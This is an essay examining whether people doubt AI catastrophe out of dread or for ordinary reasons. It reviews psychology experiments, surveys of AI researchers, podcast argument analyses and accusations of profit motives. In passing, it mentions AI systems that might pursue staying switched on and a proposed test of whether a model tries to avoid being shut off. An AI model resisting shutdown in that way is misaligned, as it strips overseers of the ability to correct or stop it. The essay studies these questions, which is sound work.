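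Warnings about AI include claims about choices and claims about facts. "If the company releases a system it cannot control, its own staff will die" is about a choice. A listener can reasonably infer that the company is less likely to release the system if it knows what would happen, which is a simple form of the avoidance argument. "If ordinary training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended, everyone will die" is about a fact, because people do not choose whether their training methods have hidden faults, even though they choose whether to train a system. A listener used to making the inference about choices could easily make it here too.

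Whether people carry the habit over is an open question. The low ratings for the argument about the sun suggest that people can tell a choice from a fact when the example is simple. AI is a harder case because a single warning may describe a dozen events, only some of which people control.

### Waiting for a better result

People may also protect a welcome belief by checking the evidence against it more thoroughly. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed colour.

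In one experiment, all the participants looked at the same blank strip. Those who had hoped it would turn green, and for whom the blank strip was therefore bad news, waited much longer to accept the result, according to a summary by the psychologist Dan Gilbert in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, one at a time. They could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. The information was damning. Participants who liked the student kept turning over cards, apparently in search of something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

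One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which what a person wants to be true affects how they think. Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal use the methods they consider most appropriate, and tend to put in more effort and pay closer attention. People with a directional goal use the methods most likely to produce the answer they want. Either goal could lead someone to watch a test strip for a long time.

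The strip experiment helps somewhat to distinguish accuracy goals from directional goals. Both groups faced the same disease, so a mistake could harm either. Someone who wrongly concludes that they are healthy may go without treatment, so a reassuring result is also worth checking carefully. If participants had cared only about accuracy, we might expect those with the reassuring result to wait too. They were hasty instead, which fits a directional goal better.

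But the two results may not have been equally believable. Suppose the strip is as accurate as the test in the earlier AI company example, and a participant also starts with a credence of 5%. An alarming result would raise that credence only to 32%, so the result would still probably be wrong, whereas a reassuring result would leave little to check. A participant who only wanted the truth would then have good reason to wait longer after an alarming result. Liking the student could have a similar effect, if people expect those they like to be clever.

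The same difficulty arises with AI. A reader who starts with a credence of 1% in catastrophe will sensibly look harder at an argument for it than at one against it, just as they would look harder at an argument that the Moon is about to break up. To detect motivated reasoning, a researcher would have to compare readers who find the conclusion equally improbable but not equally unwelcome. Ditto and Lopez held the evidence constant and reversed its meaning, but it is harder to do this while keeping both conclusions equally plausible.

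### Whether people learn less from bad news

People who check bad news more carefully may still accept it in the end. In 2011 the neuroscientists Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported evidence that people also learn less from bad news. They asked 19 participants to estimate their own chances of suffering each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, the researchers told the participant the average chance for people in similar circumstances. When the participants later estimated all their chances again, their new estimates moved further towards the average if it was lower than their first estimate, which was good news, than if it was higher.

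If people treated forecasts about AI in this way, the effect could be large. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 2% might barely raise their estimate on hearing that experts put it at 10%, while someone who began at 10% might lower theirs most of the way to 2% on hearing that figure from experts. Over many such reports, people would become too optimistic.

Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that the pattern is a statistical artefact that the method can produce even if nobody is biased. Suppose, for example, that the true average risk of some illness is 30%.

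- Ann thinks the average is 40%. She has a family history that doubles her odds, so she puts her own risk at 57%. When she learns that the average is 30%, she should lower her estimate to 46%, a fall of 11 points.
- Ben thinks the average is 20%. He has healthy habits that halve his odds, so he puts his own risk at 11%. When he learns that the average is 30%, he should raise his estimate to just under 18%, a rise of 6.5 points.

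Both were wrong about the average by 10 points, and both correct themselves perfectly. Yet Ann, who received good news, changes her estimate much more than Ben, who received bad news. A researcher who compared the two changes would wrongly infer an optimistic bias.

An experimenter can also mistake bad news for good. Suppose Cara has Ann's family history but, like Ben, thinks the average is 20%. She puts her own risk at 33%. The experimenter tells her that the average is 30% and records this as good news, because 30 is less than 33. But the illness is more common than Cara thought, so she should *raise* her estimate to 46%. Such errors can distort the comparison in either direction.

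Shah and colleagues simulated perfectly rational people doing the task and found that they could appear optimistic. They then ran five experiments, some involving pleasant events, and analysed the results in several ways. They found no evidence that people favour good news, but admitted that every available method of analysis has serious weaknesses.

In 2017 Sharot and Neil Garrett replied that Shah's experiments had flaws of their own, and that after correcting for these, people favoured good news about both pleasant and unpleasant events. In 2022 Jason Burton, working with Harris, Shah and Ulrike Hahn, tried the task with neutral events, which participants had no reason to hope for or fear. In three experiments with a total of 300 participants, they still found lopsided changes of the kind others had attributed to optimism. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis.

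The results for neutral events are the strongest evidence against the original interpretation. If a test for optimism gives a positive result when there is nothing to be optimistic about, a positive result for diseases and robberies is weak evidence of optimism. People may still learn less from bad news than from good news, but this task is not a reliable way to show it.

Even if the bias found in the task is real, the finding would be hard to apply to AI. The experimenter can tell a participant how many people get Alzheimer's disease, but nobody has such a figure for AI catastrophe. A person who hears an expert's estimate of 10% has to decide how far to trust the expert, and might have good reasons to change their own estimate only a little. Without a known right answer, we cannot say that they changed it too little because the news was bad.

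### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

The best-known experiments on rejecting a problem because of its consequences concern remedies. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argue that people may doubt that a serious problem exists because they dislike the remedies usually proposed for it, rather than the problem itself. They call this solution aversion. They reported four studies, including experiments on climate change, air pollution and crime, each with between 120 and 200 participants.

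In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, along with a policy to deal with the warming. For some, the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and for others it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* reports that only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy.

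Campbell and Kay also found solution aversion among people with liberal views on gun control, so the effect is not limited to conservatives. The problem was violent home break-ins, and the proposed remedy was either looser or tighter gun laws. Participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the number of break-ins when the remedy was looser laws.

Republicans expected more warming after reading about the free market than after reading about regulation. This resembles the mistake of doubting the danger of AI because one objects to a halt. Someone might lower a forecast of warming because they expect the proposed policy to work, but this avoidance argument does not justify the Republicans' answers. They presumably have more faith in markets than in regulation, so on that reasoning they should have expected less warming after reading about the free market.

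Other explanations do not require anyone to reason from a dislike of the remedy. Participants may have used the policy to guess who was behind the statement. A Republican who reads a forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax might suspect that an environmental campaigner wrote both, and trust the forecast less. That judgment about the source could be fair. Some participants may also have understood the question and used their answer to protest against the tax.

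Even if the remedy distorted people's beliefs, we cannot tell from the 22% and 55% figures alone which group's beliefs it distorted. The tax might have made Republicans too sceptical, or the mention of free enterprise might have made them too ready to agree. To find out, researchers would need to compare both groups with one that read about no remedy.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. If there were 30 Republicans in each group, for instance, the usual margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 23 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. According to Duke's announcement, larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

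*Not My Pandemic* (2021) extended the idea to COVID-19 in an experiment with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the text emphasised government regulation. This supports Campbell and Kay's finding on a new subject and with a larger sample, though it did not exactly repeat any of their experiments. Liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the text emphasised market solutions, but that is an opinion about a policy, which a person can oppose without doubting the disease.

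A remedy might also affect belief by making a problem seem less hopeless. In a 2011 study by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, dire messages about climate change made people with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical if the messages offered no solution, and less sceptical if they did. But *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that psychologists disagree about whether dire messages and solutions interact in this way. If the finding holds, people who hear that AI will probably kill everyone may doubt the warning more if they are told that nothing can stop it than if they are told about a remedy. The kind of remedy would then matter less than whether there was one.

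Surveys that do not vary the remedy cannot show whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans. They pointed out that doubt about climate change could be either a cause or a result of opposition to the policy.

### The missing experiment on AI

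No published experiment appears to both vary the proposed remedy and measure belief in AI risk, but several studies use parts of this design.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI. Like the climate survey, it can show that perceived risk and policy support are correlated, but not that disliking bans makes people see less risk.

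*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varied a policy, the use of safeguards. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some read that there were safeguards, some that there were none, and some read nothing about safeguards. Among the AI researchers, 56% opposed the project when there were no safeguards, compared with 18% when there were. The details of a policy can therefore strongly affect opinions about whether an AI project should go ahead. The study didn't test whether they also affect beliefs about the model, because the instructions told everyone what to believe about it.

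*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about the risk. Their median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject tended to move further. This is evidence against the idea that people simply refuse to accept such a dreadful conclusion. It is weak evidence about the public, since people who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and half of this audience already put the risk at 50% or more. Everyone also heard the same talk, so the survey can't show whether a different remedy for disbelief would have changed the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured AI experts' agreement with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying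 about" before and after a reading, but it did not compare remedies either.

An experiment that could settle the question would first ask a large sample what they think of various AI policies. A few weeks later, everyone would read the same summary of the evidence about AI risk. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to read about a halt to AI development, compulsory safety testing, or no remedy. Finally, everyone would estimate the chance of AI catastrophe *if development continues and governments adopt no new policy*. This wording stops people from lowering their estimate because they reasonably expect the remedy to work.

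Solution aversion would produce a pattern like the one in this table, which uses invented figures.

| Remedy described | Average estimate among people who oppose a halt | Average estimate among people who would accept one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 15% |
| Compulsory testing | 10% | 15% |
| Halt | 5% | 15% |

The important comparison is within the middle column, where people who read about a halt gave an estimate of 5% and the others gave 10%, though both groups had the same opinions about policy and read the same evidence. The difference between the columns proves nothing, because people who think the risk is low have good reason to oppose a halt.

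The researchers would also have to account for what a remedy implies about the person proposing it. Someone who calls for a halt presumably thinks the danger is great, and a reader might take that as a reason to think so too, or as a sign that the writer is an extremist. The researchers could remove most of this effect by telling participants that a computer picked the remedy from a list and that the summary's author had no part in the choice.

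Researchers often pay people for accurate forecasts, and doing so here could help show whether the answers are sincere. Nobody could collect a payment for correctly predicting extinction, but researchers could pay for forecasts of something that will soon be known, such as whether the next model from a particular company will try to avoid being switched off in a specified test. If reading about a halt lowered people's estimates of catastrophe but not their paid forecasts, they might have given the lower estimates to protest the policy. They might also believe that the test has little to do with catastrophe, so the researchers would need to ask about that separately.

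A second version could leave out remedies and compare catastrophe with a welcome outcome, as in the earlier test with infectious disease. Half the participants would read evidence for the catastrophe, and the rest would read evidence of the same quality for the welcome outcome. A separate group would first help choose two outcomes that people find equally likely before seeing any evidence. This would avoid the weakness in the test-strip experiment, where the bad result may also have been less plausible.

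Either version would need many more people than the experiments on climate and crime. Suppose individual estimates typically differ from the average by about 30 points, and reading about a halt lowers opponents' estimates by 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, researchers would need about 565 opponents of a halt in each of the two groups they compare. If other people did not change their estimates at all, showing that the drop is larger among opponents would require about 1,130 people in each of four groups, or roughly 4,500 altogether.

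## What surveys and interviews show about who doubts AI catastrophe

Since nobody appears to have run such an experiment, the best evidence about why people doubt AI catastrophe comes from asking them. If they doubt it mainly because it is unwelcome, their doubts should depend more on what they want than on what they think AI can do. If the disagreement is ordinary, people who doubt catastrophe and people who expect it should differ about particular facts and forecasts. Surveys can be used to test for both patterns, but most record wishes and beliefs at the same time, so they cannot show which came first.

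### Experts who have not met the arguments

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("p(doom)" is slang for how likely a person thinks AI catastrophe is). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

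Participants rated how well they knew certain technical terms and how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Of these, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew the term better were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

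Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is modest. Squaring the correlation of −0.23 shows that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Only about 23 participants knew the term, so the 29% represents six or seven people, and the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 21 points.

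Even a much stronger correlation would have several possible explanations:

- Ignorance: people who have never met the arguments have no reason to worry.
- Motive: people who find the subject unbearable avoid reading about it, so they never learn the term.
- Self-selection: people who already worry read about the subject, and may be more willing to answer a survey on it.
- Judgment: people with technical reasons to think that dangerous AI is far away see no point in learning the vocabulary.

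The safety researchers alone could produce the correlation. Suppose 10 of 100 participants are safety researchers, who all know the term and all deny that the risks are overstated. Of the other 90, 18 know the term and 72 don't, and half of each group call the risks overstated, so knowing the term makes no difference among them. Across all 100 participants, however, 9 of the 28 who know the term call the risks overstated (32%), compared with 36 of the 72 who don't (50%).

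The survey came closest to measuring motive with a question about when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI). On a five-point scale, participants who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. People who want AGI may have convinced themselves that the off switch will work, and people who dislike AGI for other reasons may have convinced themselves that it is dangerous. But people who have good reasons to trust the off switch also have less reason to delay AGI. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and see whether their wishes or their beliefs changed first.

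Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. None of them changed people's opinions much. Field thinks this may be because people were defensive. But only 87 participants got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, and a short excerpt may tell an expert little that is new. Some participants' complaints were about evidence, whatever feelings lay behind them. One wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending the trend on a graph.

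### How worried AI researchers are

The research group AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. According to Alexander, 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences took part in its 2024 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2026. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% said safety research should have a higher priority.

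Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. "Over half" in 2024 could therefore mean that researchers had become more worried, or only that the figure comes from the wording that draws the highest answers.

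Worried people may also be more likely to take part. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the share of all researchers giving at least a 10% chance would be about 20%, rather than the 40% in the survey. On the same assumption, a result of 51% would fall to about 26%.

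People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can differ greatly from AI researchers in general. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the talk, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023. Self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the Harvard question added the word "unimpeded" and AI had advanced in the meantime.

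AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which Grace wrote in 2025, gives reasons to think the bias in its own survey is much smaller. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid participants. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Most importantly, researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. A high response rate among safety enthusiasts therefore cannot explain that median.

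This check covers only the median in 2023, not the share of researchers who gave 10% or more. People also tend to give round numbers, so two groups with different views can both have a median of 5%. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that scepticism comes from ignorance. In Field's survey, people who did not know the safety terms were less concerned, but here those who had thought least about the subject were about as concerned as the rest.

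The wording of the questions may also affect the answers, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected. Someone asked for the probability of extinction may give 5% to an event they would never have mentioned unprompted. Grace does not regard the answers as reliable forecasts, but she thinks they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Surveys are evidence against the idea that experts simply refuse to consider AI catastrophe because it is unwelcome. AI researchers have more reason than most people to dislike the conclusion, because it implies that their own work could help to kill everyone. Yet about half of those surveyed in 2023 gave it a probability of at least 5%. This result doesn't show how much dread affects their estimates, since a researcher who said 10% might have said 20% for an equally likely but less terrible event.

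Not all researchers seem to dislike the remedy, either. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Someone could hold that view on policy while thinking catastrophe fairly unlikely.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

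Surveys of this kind collect numbers and ratings, while long interviews also record people's reasons. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, compared the reasons that guests gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews that often last two or three hours. In its latest version, their study covers nearly 500 episodes from 2018 to 2026. They used several language models to do the work:

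1. The models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. Two models separately break each summary into conclusions and the premises that support them, and a third compares their work and settles the final version. Each premise is about a present or past fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value.
3. The models pair every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and find the premises that conflict.
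4. They decide which conflicts are roots, meaning disagreements that the others depend on.

The table compares how often guests used each type of premise with how often it was the root of a disagreement about existential risk. If people disagreed about every type in proportion to its use, the two columns would match. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
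|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the roots of disagreement concern causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun also thinks that good AI systems could contain the damage from bad ones, whereas Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Truong and colleagues found that optimists tend to see AI as something engineers design and can therefore control, while pessimists expect abilities and failures that nobody designed.

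The models seem to have extracted the arguments accurately. Two doctoral students checked 200 of them and accepted 196 without reservation. But podcast guests are an unusual group, and the method is poorly suited to detecting an appeal to consequences, because it assumes that each speaker is trying to be coherent and supplies premises the speaker left out. Suppose a guest says, "AI won't wipe us out, because that would be the end of everything." A model might add the premise that people will work hard to prevent that. This would turn a fallacy into the avoidance argument, and the disagreement would appear in the table as one about causes.

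Truong and colleagues do not assume that the speakers are sincere. A guest who first rejected catastrophe out of dread would still have to talk for two hours, probably about how AI works. The data therefore show that the public debate is mostly about causes and forecasts, but they do not show why each guest came to favour one side. The analysis datasets are public, so another researcher could search them for arguments that go directly from the judgment that catastrophe would be bad to the claim that it will not happen.

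*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies about explosive growth, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

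If people doubted such scenarios mainly to protect their income, we might expect the company researchers to doubt them more. But a company's employees may also benefit from the belief that their product is about to transform the world. They can also see unreleased models, and people who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to take jobs at these companies.

Academics have a reason for caution that doesn't depend on whether a prediction is welcome. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces it to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. Academics learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. That habit would make them just as doubtful about a promise to cure every disease, so it passes the test of replacing the catastrophe with a welcome outcome. It is now a weaker reason to doubt rapid progress,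 because AI can already do so much that predicting its abilities takes less speculation than it used to.

The same paper mentions researchers who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who seem to live just as before. They may think the result will be harmless, think they can do nothing about it, or be avoiding the implications of something they accept. A survey of their predictions alone would not show which of these is true.

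### Little movement after months of discussion

In a study reported in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together for months of discussion to test whether they disagreed because they had not heard each other's arguments. If so, the discussions should have moved their estimates closer together. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the discussions.

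The two groups moved by similar proportions, although the concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points and the sceptics' rose by only 0.02 points. The sceptics raised their odds of catastrophe by about a fifth, and the concerned group lowered theirs by a quarter. The concerned group's odds were still about 200 times as high as the sceptics'.

Dread could explain why the sceptics barely changed their views, but not why the concerned group also kept most of its view, since that view gave them no comfort. The concerned group may have had other things to protect, such as a reputation or years of work. Both groups may also have been reasonable, since people who already knew the other side's main arguments would have little reason to change their minds on hearing them again.

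Events that the forecasters could observe by 2030 explained little of the gap between the two groups. Both saw considerable danger from AI over the next thousand years, so part of their disagreement was about how fast things will happen. Truong and colleagues cite the project to support their own finding, because it also traced the disagreement to causes and forecasts rather than moral values. Without an early test, the matter will be hard to settle soon, and a sceptic who still says 0.1% in 2030 will not necessarily be ignoring the evidence.

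### Accusations of profit

People on each side often attribute the other's views to money. Some accuse AI companies of warning about extinction for profit, and Alexander describes three versions of this accusation. The first is that companies advertise their products' power by calling them dangerous. The second is that they want to distract people from present harms. The third, which he says is the most popular, is that they hope governments will trust only a few large companies with the technology and ban everyone else.

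Alexander considers all three clearly false, partly because the leaders who give these warnings were worried before they had companies to promote. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took part in a debate with Yudkowsky about the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. By 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was worrying publicly about an arms race between developers. Profits from Anthropic cannot have caused a belief that Amodei held years before he founded it. They could still affect how loudly the company repeats its warnings and which regulations it asks for.

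Alexander's other main reason is that experts outside the companies are just as concerned. The surveys broadly support him. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, industry and academic researchers each gave a median estimate of at least 5%. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, although only about 18 people from industry took part. Neither survey measured the views of company leaders, who are the main targets of the accusation.

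He also points to people who gave something up to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. People seldom make such sacrifices to spread a warning they do not believe, so these are strong evidence of sincerity. They are weaker evidence that the warning is correct, because sincere people are often wrong.

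Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt". This denial alone is weak evidence, because a marketer would say the same. Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they speak to the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If the warnings were advertising, we would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon, who is only one witness, reports the opposite.

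Some people make the opposite accusation, that industry money drives the attacks on people who warn about AI. To investigate this, Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Some tweets called effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, a "doomer cult", and others linked AI safety to the "woke left". All nine lines of attack became more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

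Johnston found that much of this activity came from accounts tied to the AI industry, the White House and political groups that oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funds some of this political advocacy. Johnston also acknowledged that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI, and that some of the busiest critics have no known links to the industry. A few of these critics are on the political left and dismiss the warnings as industry hype.

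A sudden rise in attacks could come from a coordinated campaign, or from many people reacting separately to a thread that had 173 million views. Johnston also chose the accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so the sample cannot show what share of all sceptics have ties to the industry. It is even weaker evidence about the academics in Field's survey, who were not campaigning. Many of the attacks concern regulation or the character of safety advocates, not the likelihood of catastrophe, and the people making them may want to prevent a law without having a firm opinion about extinction.

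### Why a motive does not refute an argument

A person's motive weakens their testimony, but it doesn't weaken an argument whose premises other people can check. A sensible buyer will discount an estate agent's remark that a house is dry, because an agent who earns a commission might say so either way. But if the agent hands over a damp meter, the buyer can test the walls without relying on the agent's word.

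Outsiders can only partly check much of the evidence about AI. When a company publishes a test of its own unreleased model, they can examine the reasoning, but they have to trust the company about what the model did and which results it left out. Similarly, an agent selling a house may steer the buyer away from a damp wall. If the company has a motive to mislead, that is a reason to ask for the missing results or for someone independent to repeat the test.

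We should treat dread like any other motive. Suppose a sceptic argues that AI systems will depend on human-run factories for decades, but admits that they first rejected AI catastrophe because they could not bear to think about it. The admission is a good reason to give less weight to their opinion that catastrophe is unlikely. To judge their argument, we still have to find out how long AI systems will depend on human-run factories.
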